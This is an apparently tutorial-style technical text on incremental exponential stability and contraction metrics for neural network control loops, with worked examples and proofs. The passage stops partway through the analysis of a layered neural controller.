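# Incremental exponential stability for neural network controllers: the guarantee and how to check it

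## What incremental exponential stability promises about a control loop

A dynamical system is incrementally exponentially stable when any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate, whatever states they start from. Control engineers apply this property to a machine and its controller running together. When it holds, two identical robot arms that start in different postures soon move almost identically if they have the same controller and receive the same outside signals. The property suits neural network controllers because a test on derivatives can establish it, and a network's derivatives are easy to compute.

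### Plant, policy and closed loop

The plant is the system under control. A vector x lists its state (for an arm, the joint angles and joint speeds), a vector u lists the commands it receives (motor torques), and a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u, t) gives its motion. The policy π is the neural network that computes the command from the state, u = π(x). Putting the two together gives the closed loop:

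dx/dt = f(x, π(x), t)

This equation has no free command, so the starting state determines the solution x(t), which is called a trajectory. The equation includes t as a separate variable to allow for outside signals, such as a reference path for the arm to follow. A loop whose equation does not include t separately is called autonomous.

A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. The policy's Jacobian ∂π/∂x has a row for each command and a column for each input, and each entry measures how strongly that command reacts to that input. By the chain rule, the closed loop has the Jacobian J = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x), so the network enters this expression only through ∂π/∂x. The displacement δx is the infinitesimal difference between two neighbouring trajectories at the same moment. Subtracting one trajectory's equation of motion from the other's and keeping first-order terms gives d(δx)/dt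 = J δx, which is linear in δx even when the loop is strongly nonlinear.

### The definition

A closed loop is incrementally exponentially stable if there are positive constants C and β such that, for every pair of trajectories x₁ and x₂ and every starting time t₀,

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ C · exp(−β(t − t₀)) · |x₁(t₀) − x₂(t₀)| for all t ≥ t₀.

The bars stand for Euclidean length. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, write the bound from time zero only. Forni and Sepulchre (2012), in *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis*, require it from every starting time and also allow distances other than the Euclidean one. The starting time makes no difference for an autonomous loop, but it can for a time-varying one. In that case the stricter version, which covers every starting time, is the useful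 one, because a robot may get knocked off course at any moment.

The rate β sets how fast the bound shrinks. The overshoot C limits how far the distance can grow at first, and it must be at least 1 because the bound has to hold at t = t₀. With C = 5 and β = 2 per second, the bound falls back to the initial distance after 0.8 seconds and to 1% of the initial distance after 3.1 seconds.

The gap between two trajectories often grows at first. For example, a cart on a stiff, well-damped spring might have a position p that obeys d²p/dt² = −100p − 20 dp/dt. If two copies of the cart are released from rest one centimetre apart, their speeds differ by 3.7 centimetres per second a tenth of a second later, so they are almost four times as far apart in the plane of position and speed as at the start. The gap then dies away. A change of units would change the factor of four, and therefore C, but not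 the possible decay rates.

The definition requires a single C and a single β that work for every pair of trajectories. Forni and Sepulchre give an example that fails this requirement, dθ/dt = −sin θ, which describes a pendulum in thick oil, with θ = 0 hanging down and θ = π balanced upright. Every pendulum that starts short of upright sinks to the bottom, and any two of them satisfy an exponential bound with β = 1 and a C that depends on the pair. But two that start close together near the top move apart before they converge. Solving the equation shows that a small gap between them grows by a factor of up to 1/sin θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting angle. This factor is about 24 at 3.1 radians and 628 at 3.14, and it grows without limit as θ₀ approaches π. No single C covers every pair, so the system is not incrementally exponentially stable over the full range of angles short of upright.

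The pendulum regains the property if its angle is restricted to between −a and a, with a less than π. The same solution then gives β = 1 and C = 1/cos²(a/2), which is 2 when the range reaches the horizontal (a = π/2) and about 200 when it reaches 3 radians. A regional claim like this covers only pairs of trajectories that start in a specified set of states. The set must be forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting inside ever leaves, because the bound stops applying once a trajectory exits. For a global claim, the set is the whole state space.

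Actuator limits often leave a loop incrementally exponentially stable on a bounded region but not globally. *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013) considers dx/dt = −sat(x), where sat(x) equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at ±1 beyond. Trajectories from 100 and 101 both move towards zero at speed 1, so the gap between them stays exactly 1 for 99 units of time. Starting farther out prolongs this without limit, so no constants work globally. On the region |x| ≤ 10, a direct calculation shows that β = 1 works with C ≈ 8,100, and β = 0.1 works with C ≈ 2.5. Both pairs hold for the same loop on the same region, so a quoted rate β means little without its overshoot C.

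For digital controllers, which act at discrete steps, *Closed-Loop Finite-Time Analysis of Suboptimal Online Control* (2023) replaces the exponential with λᵏ after k steps, where λ is between 0 and 1. A loop with rate β sampled every h seconds has λ = exp(−βh).

### Four small loops

The first test case is dx/dt = −x + sin t. The driving term is the same for both trajectories and cancels from their difference e, leaving de/dt = −e. The difference shrinks exactly as exp(−t), so the loop satisfies the definition globally with C = 1 and β = 1. The loop has no equilibrium, but every trajectory converges to the same wave, (sin t − cos t)/2, which lags the driving term by an eighth of a cycle.

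All trajectories of dx/dt = −x³ converge to zero, and so to each other, but too slowly for the loop to be incrementally exponentially stable. A trajectory from x₀ follows x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t), so its distance from the trajectory at zero falls only like one over the square root of time. That distance takes 1.5 time units to halve from a start at 1, 150 from 0.1 and 15,000 from 0.01, whereas an exponential bound would limit the halving time to at most ln(2C)/β for every pair of trajectories. Shrinking the region does not help, because every trajectory ends up near zero, where the restoring slope vanishes. Adding a linear term gives dx/dt = −x³ − εx, which is incrementally exponentially stable with C = 1 and β = ε for any positive ε.

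The loop dx/dt = x − x³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Two trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01 move apart, and the gap between them grows from 0.02 and approaches 2. Starting them closer together on either side of 0 makes the ratio of final gap to initial gap arbitrarily large, so no constant C works for the whole state space. The property does hold for x ≥ 0.6, with C = 1 and β = 0.08, because the slope 1 − 3x² is at most −0.08 there and trajectories cannot leave that region.

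The last case is an autonomous oscillator. In polar coordinates, let dr/dt = r(1 − r²) and dφ/dt = 1. Every trajectory except the one resting at the centre spirals onto the unit circle, which is a limit cycle, and keeps going round it. Two trajectories that start a quarter turn apart on the circle stay at distance √2, so the system does not meet the definition, even though the cycle attracts strongly.

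The oscillator fails because any autonomous loop with incremental exponential stability must come to rest. In an autonomous loop, a trajectory delayed by a moment is also a trajectory, so the definition bounds the distance between the two. Dividing that distance by the delay and letting the delay go to zero gives a bound on speed, so |dx/dt| at time t is at most C·exp(−βt) times its initial value. The remaining path is therefore at most C/β times the initial speed in length, and the state converges to an equilibrium. Tsukamoto and colleagues state this conclusion for contracting systems, the ones that pass the derivative test, when the dynamics don't depend on time. Song, Slotine and Pham (2023), in *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning*, write more loosely that trajectories converge to limit behaviours such as equilibria or limit cycles, but an autonomous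 loop with incremental exponential stability cannot have limit cycles.

### Tasks the property rules out

A loop that is incrementally exponentially stable on its whole operating region cannot settle into different end states depending on where it starts. This rules out a gripper that should stay open if it began open and closed if it began closed, because it has two stable states, like dx/dt = x − x³. The restriction also affects tasks with a single goal. Suppose a policy steers a mobile robot left around a pillar from some positions and right from others. Two robots that start arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the dividing line will move at least the pillar's width apart before they meet at the goal, and no fixed C allows that for all such starts.

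An autonomous loop with incremental exponential stability also cannot sustain a periodic motion, so the policy cannot generate a walking gait or a stirring motion from the robot's state alone. Adding an internal clock to the network does not help if the clock counts as part of the state, because two clocks that start out of phase stay out of phase.

Both kinds of behaviour are possible again if an external signal, common to all trajectories, supplies the choice or the rhythm. For example, a planner can send the loop a path that goes left, or a metronome can drive the gait. In *Convergent Systems*, Pavlov and van de Wouw (2017) state that, for a closely related class of systems, a constant input produces a constant steady state and a periodic input produces a steady state with the same period. An incrementally exponentially stable loop with a periodic input behaves this way because C·exp(−βt)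 drops below 1 after enough periods. The map from the current state to the state at that later time then brings all points closer together by a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed point theorem, this map has exactly one fixed point on a closed region, and the trajectory through that point is the periodic one.

In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues prove a bound on how closely such a loop follows an equilibrium that moves with an outside parameter. If the system contracts at rate c, and its right-hand side changes by at most ℓ per unit change in the parameter, its long-run distance from the equilibrium is at most ℓ/c² times the parameter's speed. The simplest tracker, dx/dt = −k(x − r(t)), has ℓ = c = k, so the bound is the speed of r divided by k, which is exactly the lag when r moves steadily.

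A certificate of incremental exponential stability shows that trajectories converge to one another, but not that they converge to the desired motion. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + eᵗ, which satisfies the definition with C = 1 and β = 1 even though every trajectory grows without bound. Pavlov and van de Wouw therefore split the design of a tracking controller into two parts. Feedback makes trajectories converge to one another, and a feedforward signal ensures that the desired motion is one of them.

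### Neighbouring notions

Ordinary exponential stability compares each trajectory with an equilibrium. A loop that has an equilibrium and is incrementally exponentially stable is also stable in this ordinary sense, but the converse is false. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂. The cross terms cancel in the squared distance from the origin, so the distance shrinks exactly as exp(−t) from any starting point. They point out that the same argument doesn't work for displacements between trajectories. A direct calculation shows further that the system is not globally incrementally exponentially stable. Along the trajectory that starts at (0, R), a small sideways displacement changes by the factor exp(−t + R(1 − exp(−t))). For R = 5 it grows 11-fold before it shrinks, and for R = 10 about 800-fold, even though every trajectory approaches the origin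 exponentially.

Incremental asymptotic stability requires trajectories that start close to stay close and the distance between them to tend to zero, but it sets no minimum rate of decay. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) notes that the exponential version is strictly stronger in discrete time. The loop dx/dt = −x³ shows that this is also true in continuous time, because it is incrementally asymptotically stable but not exponentially so. The difference matters in practice because disturbances have time to accumulate when the distance shrinks slowly.

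Input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, bounds the distance between a loop's state and an equilibrium by a decaying term plus a term that depends on the size of an input w, usually a disturbance. Within that bound, two trajectories under the same input may remain apart indefinitely. For example, the system dx/dt = −x³ + 3x² − 2.5x + w is input-to-state stable, and every trajectory goes to zero when w = 0. But when w is held at 0.5, the system has two stable equilibria, near 0.29 and 1.71, so the final state depends on the starting state. An incrementally exponentially stable loop cannot have two stable equilibria under any fixed input for which the property holds.

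The most closely related property is convergence as the Russian school defines it, which requires that one bounded solution exists for all time, past and future, and attracts every other solution. Rüffer and colleagues show that neither convergence nor incremental asymptotic stability implies the other. In dx/dt = t − x, trajectories approach each other but no solution is bounded. Their example of a convergent system that is not incrementally asymptotically stable has trajectories that spiral in towards one solution, turning faster the farther they are from it. Two trajectories that start close together but far from that solution can therefore be on opposite sides of it within half a unit of time. The two properties are equivalent on a compact forward invariant region. Claims about learned controllers usually concern such regions, where the choice between the two properties matters little.

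### From differential equations to learned controllers

Mathematicians arrived at the idea several times. Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis* (2005), traced it to a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis and found related results by Seifert (1958), Opial (1960) and Hartman (1961). Seifert seems not to have known of Lewis's work when he wrote his paper, and later published a short note acknowledging it. In the Soviet Union the term "convergence" dates from the 1950s, according to Pavlov and van de Wouw. Demidovich later extended the idea to systems with arbitrary time-dependence and gave a simple sufficient condition for it, a matrix inequality on the Jacobian. Lohmiller and Slotine introduced the subject to control engineers in 1998 as contraction analysis, which lets the measure of distance vary with state and time. Work on learned controllers followed. Tsukamoto (2023), in *Contraction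 Theory for Robust Learning-based Control*, applied the methods to hardware, using thruster-driven spacecraft simulators and swarms of up to 20 small drones. Song and colleagues used contraction to constrain policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a reward.

Training for reward alone does not ensure stability. Song and colleagues report from a companion study that a locally optimal policy can be unstable for some of the physical conditions it trained on, even when a better policy exists that is stable for all of them. To check such a policy by classical methods, an engineer would first have to find its equilibrium by solving f(x, π(x)) = 0 for a network with thousands of weights, then find it again whenever conditions moved it. In manipulation, contact forces move it constantly. Checking incremental stability does not require finding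 the equilibrium. In dx/dt = −x + w, for example, a constant push w shifts the equilibrium to w but leaves the Jacobian at −1. With a nonlinear network, the shift moves the loop to states where the Jacobian differs, so the check has to cover a whole region. A load that changes the arm's inertia also changes f itself, which requires a new check.

Exponential convergence also limits the effect of disturbances, provided the loop stays where the property holds, because old errors fade at a known rate as new ones come in. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat a network's learning error, its deviation from the controller it should imitate, as another disturbance. They derive a long-run bound on the distance from the target trajectory that is proportional to this error.

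## The contraction inequality and how it proves the promise

Checking incremental exponential stability from its definition would mean following every pair of trajectories for all time. Contraction theory instead uses a matrix inequality that involves one state and one moment at a time. If the inequality holds throughout a suitable region, the exponential bound follows by a short proof, with explicit values for β and C.

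### The inequality

The inequality concerns the closed-loop Jacobian from the previous section,

J = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x),

which governs displacements through d(δx)/dt = J δx. The Euclidean length of a displacement may grow at first even when the loop converges, as it does for the cart on its spring. Contraction theory therefore measures displacements with a contraction metric M, a symmetric positive definite matrix that may vary with state and time. The squared length of δx becomes δxᵀMδx instead of δxᵀδx. All eigenvalues of M must stay between two positive constants m₁ and m₂. In symbols, m₁I ⪯ M ⪯ m₂I, where A ⪯ B means that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every vector v.

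The contraction inequality with rate β is

dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2βM.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, write the inequality in this form for a plant with a neural policy. They call a set of states a contraction region if the inequality holds throughout the set with one metric and one positive rate.

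The term dM/dt is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory, ∂M/∂t + Σᵢ (∂M/∂xᵢ) fᵢ(x, π(x), t). If M is constant, this term is zero and the network affects the inequality mainly through its Jacobian, though the network's output also matters if the partial derivatives of f depend on u. If M varies with state, the output always matters because it helps determine how the state moves.

Two special cases of the inequality are much older. With M = I, it requires the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, to have no eigenvalue above −β. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* points out that this is Krasovskii's theorem for autonomous systems. For a linear loop dx/dt = Ax with constant M, Tsukamoto shows that the inequality reduces to Lyapunov's condition that MA + AᵀM be negative definite.

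### From the inequality to the exponential bound

Take a trajectory in the contraction region and a displacement δx that travels with it, and let V = δxᵀMδx. The product rule gives one term for the change in M and two for the change in δx:

dV/dt = δxᵀ(dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM)δx ≤ −2βV.

The factor of 2 is there because V is a squared length. The length itself shrinks at rate β.

Integrating in time comes next. Since dV/dt ≤ −2βV, the product exp(2βt)·V never increases, so V(t) ≤ exp(−2β(t − t₀))·V(t₀). The bounds on the metric give m₁|δx|² ≤ V ≤ m₂|δx|². Using the lower bound at time t and the upper bound at time t₀, then taking square roots, gives

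|δx(t)| ≤ √(m₂/m₁) · exp(−β(t − t₀)) · |δx(t₀)|.

This covers infinitesimal displacements. For two trajectories a finite distance apart, draw the straight segment between their starting states and label its points by a number s from 0 to 1. Let every point on the segment move as the closed loop dictates. At time t the segment has become a curve x(s, t) that runs from x₁(t) to x₂(t). Its tangent ∂x/∂s obeys the same equation as a displacement, because the order of the two derivatives does not matter:

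∂/∂t (∂x/∂s) = ∂/∂s f(x, π(x), t) = J ∂x/∂s.

Each small piece of the curve therefore satisfies the bound for displacements. Adding up the pieces shows that the curve's length at time t is at most √(m₂/m₁)·exp(−β(t − t₀)) times the length of the original segment. The segment's length is the initial distance between the trajectories, and the distance at time t cannot exceed the length of a curve that joins them. Hence

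|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ √(m₂/m₁) · exp(−β(t − t₀)) · |x₁(t₀) − x₂(t₀)|,

which is the definition of incremental exponential stability with C = √(m₂/m₁). The whole curve must stay in the contraction region, and not just its two ends. A convex forward invariant region is enough to ensure this, as Preciado (2026) notes in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*.

Other write-ups, including Tsukamoto's and a short note titled *contraction proof*, integrate V along the curve instead of using the curve's length. This integral shrinks at rate 2β, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the same bound on distance.

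Harapanahalli and colleagues define the distance between two states as the length of the shortest path between them, as measured by M. They show that this distance shrinks by a factor of exp(−β(t − t₀)), with no constant in front, provided that path and the two trajectories stay inside the region. The overshoot factor √(m₂/m₁) comes entirely from converting this result to Euclidean distance.

The proof needs both bounds on M. For example, the system dx/dt = x has J = 1 and its trajectories diverge, yet the time-varying "metric" M = exp(−4t) satisfies the inequality with β = 1, since −4M + 2M = −2M. The proof fails here because M tends to zero, so no positive m₁ exists and a small V no longer implies a small displacement.

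The pendulum in thick oil, dθ/dt = −sin θ, shows why the metric needs an upper bound. The variable z = tan(θ/2) obeys dz/dt = −z exactly. Measuring displacements in z instead of θ means using the metric M = 1/(4cos⁴(θ/2)), which satisfies the inequality with β = 1 at every angle short of upright. On the range from −a to a, M is smallest at the bottom and largest at the ends, so √(m₂/m₁) = 1/cos²(a/2), the same constant the exact solution gave in the previous section. As a approaches π, m₂ and C grow without limit.

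### The same test in other coordinates

Any positive definite M can be written as ΘᵀΘ with Θ an invertible matrix. Then δz = Θδx is the displacement in new local coordinates, and δxᵀMδx is its ordinary squared length |δz|². Differentiating δz gives

d(δz)/dt = F δz, with F = (dΘ/dt + ΘJ)Θ⁻¹.

The contraction inequality holds exactly when every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of F, (F + Fᵀ)/2, is at most −β. This follows from multiplying out Θᵀ(F + Fᵀ)Θ, which gives dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM. Because Θ is invertible, that expression is ⪯ −2βΘᵀΘ exactly when F + Fᵀ ⪯ −2βI.

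The matrix F is called the generalized Jacobian. Tsukamoto writes the test as a bound on the largest eigenvalue of F, but the proof uses δzᵀFδz, which depends only on the symmetric part of F. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* states the condition explicitly for the Hermitian part, which for a real matrix is the symmetric part. Implementations of the test should use the symmetric part.

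In this form, finding M means finding coordinates in which every small gap shrinks from the start. For the pendulum, tan(θ/2) is one such coordinate.

### The converse

A loop that fails the inequality with one metric may still be incrementally exponentially stable, because another metric may work. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2022) applies the contraction theorem to a loop with a neural policy and calls the inequality necessary and sufficient. Necessary here means that every incrementally exponentially stable loop satisfies the inequality with some metric. The claim is correct under suitable conditions, but the usual short argument for it has a gap.

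Tsukamoto gives that argument, assuming that displacements obey |δx(t)|² ≤ k|δx(0)|²exp(−2βt). If M starts at kI at time zero and evolves so that the contraction inequality holds with equality, then V equals k|δx(0)|²exp(−2βt), which is at least |δx(t)|², so M ⪰ I. This bounds M from below but not from above. Giesl (2018), in *Converse theorem on a contraction metric for a periodic orbit*, remarks that the metric in Lohmiller and Slotine's original converse depends on time and will in general become unbounded. For example, for the loop dx/dt = −x with the valid but cautious rate β = 0.5, the construction gives M = k·exp(t), so m₂ is infinite and the proof above gives no finite C.

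An integral over the future closes the gap. Assume that the loop satisfies the definition with constants C and β on a convex forward invariant region, from every starting time. Assume also that J is continuous and that its norm never exceeds some L. Choose any positive rate β′ below β and define M by

δxᵀMδx = ∫ exp(2β′(τ − t)) |δx(τ)|² dτ, with τ running from t to infinity.

The squared length V of a displacement δx is now a weighted total of its squared Euclidean size over all future time. Differentiating gives dV/dt = −2β′V − |δx|², so the contraction inequality holds with rate β′. Since |δx(τ)| is at most C·exp(−β(τ − t))|δx(t)|, M is at most C²/(2(β − β′)) times the identity. Since a displacement cannot shrink faster than exp(−L(τ − t)), M is at least 1/(2(L − β′)) times the identity. The metric therefore certifies any rate β′ below the true rate β, with overshoot C·√((L − β′)/(β − β′)).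 This overshoot is generally larger than the true C and can grow without limit as β′ approaches β.

For an autonomous loop on a bounded region, ordinary exponential stability is enough to guarantee that a contraction metric exists. Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad (2019), in *Computation and verification of contraction metrics for exponentially stable equilibria*, state a theorem for systems with a twice continuously differentiable right-hand side and an exponentially stable equilibrium. For any smooth positive definite matrix Q(x), the equation dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM = −Q has exactly one solution M on the equilibrium's basin of attraction. M is positive definite and is a contraction metric on every compact subset of the basin.

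The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂ from the previous section lacks the incremental property globally, but by the theorem it has the property on every disc around the origin, because each disc is convex and forward invariant. The constant gets worse as the disc grows.

None of this tells an engineer what M is. In the theorem, M is again an integral over the future,

M(x) = ∫ Φ(τ)ᵀ Q(x(τ)) Φ(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to infinity,

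where x(τ) is the trajectory that starts at x, and Φ(τ) is the matrix that carries an initial displacement to its value at time τ. Evaluating the integral exactly requires the solution of the closed loop from every state, for all future time. Someone who had those solutions could read off the convergence directly and would not need a metric.

Giesl and colleagues solve the equation for M approximately at scattered points, interpolate the result over a triangulation of the state space, and then check a finite number of inequalities that, if they hold, prove the interpolated metric is valid. They prove that the procedure always succeeds if the points are dense enough and the triangulation is fine enough. The number of points needed to fill a region at a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits small systems best. For larger systems, designers guess a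 form for M, optimise it, or train a second network to represent it.

### Limits on the policy's Jacobian

For a given plant and metric, the contraction inequality limits how strongly the network may react to its inputs. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two scalar plants. For dx/dt = −x + u, the closed-loop Jacobian is −1 + π′(x), where π′ is the slope of the policy, so the Jacobian is negative when the slope is below 1. For dx/dt = −x + 20u, the Jacobian is −1 + 20π′(x), so the slope must be below 0.05. To certify a rate β with a constant metric, the slope can be at most 1 − β for the first plant and (1 − β)/20 for the second.

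A policy with slope 0.5 therefore gives the first plant a rate of 0.5, but makes displacements on the second plant grow as exp(9t). Song and colleagues trace the unstable trained policies from the previous section to this dependence on the plant. Training maximises the average reward over many versions of a machine, but each version has its own stability limit, which does not depend on how often that version occurs in training, so a policy may raise its average reward while crossing the limit for a few versions.

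A slope below 1 at every state is not enough. The policy π(x) = √(1 + x²) has slope x/√(1 + x²), which is always below 1 but approaches 1 as x grows. On the plant −x + u, it gives dx/dt = √(1 + x²) − x, which is always positive, so the state increases forever. Incremental exponential stability on the whole line would instead make the state converge to a fixed value. The inequality excludes this policy because no single positive β works for all x.

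The slope may exceed 1 in places if the metric varies with state. For example, the policy π(x) = x − sin x on the same plant gives the closed loop dx/dt = −sin x, which is the oily pendulum again. The policy's slope is 1 − cos x, which exceeds 1 beyond a quarter turn and approaches 2 near upright. The loop still has rate 1 on any range from −a to a with a below π, because the metric 1/(4cos⁴(x/2)) falls quickly enough along each trajectory to offset the growth in the gap between nearby trajectories. At an equilibrium the state does not move, so a metric that depends only on state has dM/dt = 0 and the slope limit of 1 still applies there.

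In continuous time, neither plant puts a lower limit on the slope, so a very strong correction is acceptable, but a digital controller introduces a limit. Song and colleagues approximate a loop sampled every Δt seconds by taking one straight step per sample, and find that the Jacobian must lie between −2/Δt and 0. With 100 samples a second, the slope for the plant −x + 20u must be between −9.95 and 0.05. If the slope is below −9.95, each step overshoots the target by more than the error it was correcting.

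With several states, the limit becomes a region in the space of possible Jacobians. For example, a unit mass pushed by a force u has position p and speed v, with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. If k₁ and k₂ are the derivatives of the network's output u with respect to p and v, the closed-loop Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (k₁, k₂). No network can satisfy the contraction inequality here under the identity metric. The top left entry is zero whatever the network does, because dp/dt does not depend on p. The Jacobian's symmetric part has the same zero on its diagonal, so it always has an eigenvalue of at least zero.

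The coordinates z = (p, p + v) work better. In these coordinates the symmetric part of F has −1 and 1 + k₂ on its diagonal and (k₁ − k₂)/2 off it. A rate of 0.5 then requires

(k₁ − k₂)² ≤ −3 − 2k₂

at every state. The reaction to speed must be −1.5 or lower, and the reaction to position must be close to it. At k₂ = −3, for example, k₁ may lie anywhere between −4.73 and −1.27. The overshoot is 2.62 for every network that meets this condition, because it depends only on the metric.

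The set of allowed pairs (k₁, k₂) is the inside of a parabola, so the average of two allowed pairs is also allowed. More generally, the set of allowed policy Jacobians at a given state is convex if M is constant and ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂u do not depend on u, because the inequality is then linear in the Jacobian.

### One loop, three metrics

Preciado built the following loop from a known metric, as a benchmark for programs that learn metrics:

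dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁².

Its Jacobian has rows (−1, 0) and (2x₁, −1). Preciado's region is the square where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2, but trajectories can leave it because x₂ rises at speed 2 at the corner (2, 2). The calculations below instead use the strip |x₁| ≤ 2 with no limit on x₂, which is convex and forward invariant. The inequality is the same there because the Jacobian does not depend on x₂.

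The identity metric is the simplest to try. The symmetric part of J has −1 on the diagonal and x₁ off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are −1 + |x₁| and −1 − |x₁|. The larger eigenvalue is zero at |x₁| = 1 and positive beyond it, so the identity metric does not certify contraction on the strip. On the narrower strip |x₁| ≤ 0.5, it gives a rate of 0.5 with no overshoot.

A constant metric that weights x₁ more heavily does work. With M = diag(p, 1), the matrix MJ + JᵀM + 2βM has −2p(1 − β) and −2(1 − β) on the diagonal and 2x₁ off it. For β below 1, it has no positive eigenvalue exactly when p(1 − β)² ≥ x₁². At the edge of the strip x₁² = 4, so p must be at least 4/(1 − β)². The smallest allowed p gives an overshoot of √p = 2/(1 − β). At rate 0.5, p is 16 and the overshoot is 4. The overshoot reaches 20 at rate 0.9 and grows without limit as the rate approaches 1. Preciado's choice, diag(12,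 1), certifies a rate of 0.4 with an overshoot of 3.46.

The third metric comes from the coordinates z = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²), which satisfy dz/dt = −z. Here Θ has rows (1, 0) and (2x₁, 1), and F = −I, so the rate is exactly 1. No metric can certify a faster rate, because the gap between two trajectories in x₁ shrinks exactly as exp(−t). The metric M = ΘᵀΘ has determinant 1 and trace 2 + 4x₁². At |x₁| = 2 its eigenvalues are 17.94 and 0.0557, the extremes over the whole strip, so the overshoot is 17.9. Leaving dΘ/dt out of F gives a matrix whose symmetric part has the same eigenvalues as under the identity metric, so a valid metric would appear to fail.

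Rescaling one coordinate cuts the overshoot by more than half. The coordinates (√17·x₁, x₂ + x₁²) also obey dz/dt = −z, so the rate remains 1, but the overshoot falls to 4 + √17, or about 8.1. Many metrics give the same rate, and the first one was a poor choice among them.

This loop is simple enough that the integral in Giesl and colleagues' theorem can also be evaluated directly. With Q = I, it gives the metric with rows (1/2 + x₁²/3, x₁/3) and (x₁/3, 1/2). Substituting this into the left side of the contraction inequality gives −I, so the metric is valid. The certified rate is 1/(2m₂) = 0.24, less than a quarter of the true rate, with an overshoot of 3.1. Giesl notes that this weakness is general to the construction, because solving an equation for M is convenient for computation but does not recover the exponential rate of attraction.

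The table compares the metrics on the strip. Its last column comes from a disturbance bound that Tsukamoto proves. If a disturbance of size at most d acts on one of two trajectories, the distance between them is eventually at most about d·C/β, provided the states involved stay in the contraction region.

| Metric | Rate β | Overshoot C | C/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | none | none | none |
| diag(16, 1) | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
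| From z = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) | 1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| From z = (√17·x₁, x₂ + x₁²) | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Integral with Q = I | 0.24 | 3.1 | 13 |

A certificate needs to state β and C together, for the same metric and region, because neither the rate nor the overshoot alone shows how tight the bound is. The metric from z = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) has twice the rate of diag(16, 1), but its bound on the distance between trajectories is looser for the first 3 units of time, and its bound on the effect of a disturbance is more than twice as large. The integral metric has the smallest overshoot, but its bound takes about 24 time units to fall to 1% of the initial distance, compared with 12 for diag(16, 1) and 7.5 for the metric from z. Publishing M as well lets others recompute β and C.

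These overshoots are all upper limits, and the loop does better than any of them. Solving the equations shows that an initial gap (e₁, e₂) between two trajectories becomes, after time t, exp(−t) times (e₁, e₂ + s(1 − exp(−t))e₁), where s is the sum of their starting values of x₁. On the strip, the smallest valid constants are C = 4.2 for a rate of 1 and about 1.75 for a rate of 0.5, and no gap grows by more than 25%. A large certified overshoot may therefore reflect the choice of metric more than the behaviour of the loop, so it can be worth trying another metric before redesigning the policy.

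## Neural policies with transformation layers at input and output

Whether a loop passes the contraction inequality depends on the metric, and Song and colleagues build the metric into the controller. They put one matrix before the network and another after it, and apply the contraction test to the signals between the matrices. They also feed the network the running integral of its first input. Their stability theorem for this design has several gaps. A test on the exact Jacobian of the loop avoids these gaps and is no harder to run.

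### The layered controller

The plant is dy/dt = f(y, u), where the state y usually measures the error from a goal. The transformation layers T_y and T_a are invertible matrices, and the controller computes four signals in turn:

- z = T_y y, the transformed state
- w = ∫ z dτ from time 0 to t, its running integral
- a = π(z, w), the network's output, or auxiliary command
- u = T_a a, the command that reaches the plant

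Constant layers don't extend what the controller can do, because a designer could multiply T_y into the network's first weight matrix and T_a into its last. But they set the coordinates (z, a) in which the test measures displacements. Song and colleagues compute their layers from an eigenvector and a QR decomposition, so that the loop splits into a chain of small subsystems. The next section examines the eigenvalue conditions that accompany this choice.

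In the 2024 conference version, Song and colleagues assume that y and u have the same number of components. A robot arm has twice as many states as motor torques, since each joint has an angle and a speed, so they use a weighted sum of position error and velocity error, y = K₁e + K₂ de/dt, with one component per torque. If y stays at zero, each component of the position error e decays exponentially at its own rate K₁/K₂.

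The integral input w removes steady errors. Suppose a constant push c acts on a plant, so that dy/dt = −2y + u + c. With u = −y, the error y settles at c/3. With u = −y + qw and q negative, the error can settle only at zero, because w keeps changing while y is not zero. In their companion study, Song and colleagues prove this more generally: if the loop is incrementally exponentially stable in a convex region and ∂π/∂w has full rank, the only possible equilibrium has zero error. They wanted to prevent drift that training can encourage. Training episodes have a fixed length, so a policy can collect a high reward by keeping the robot near the goal until the episode ends, even if the robot would drift away afterwards.

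### The matrix F

Write P = ∂π/∂z and Q = ∂π/∂w for the two parts of the policy's Jacobian. If the layers depend on time but not on the state, then δz = T_y δy and δu = T_a δa. The product rule and the plant's equation give

d(δz)/dt = A δz + B δa, with A = (dT_y/dt + T_y ∂f/∂y) T_y⁻¹ and B = T_y (∂f/∂u) T_a.

The network gives δa = P δz + Q δw. Song and colleagues differentiate this in time, ignore the changes in P and Q, and use d(δw)/dt = δz. The result is

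d(δa)/dt = (PA + Q) δz + PB δa.

Stacked together, the two equations read

d/dt (δz, δa) = F (δz, δa), with F = [[A, B], [PA + Q, PB]],

where the inner brackets list the rows. No derivative of T_a appears, because the network produces a directly.

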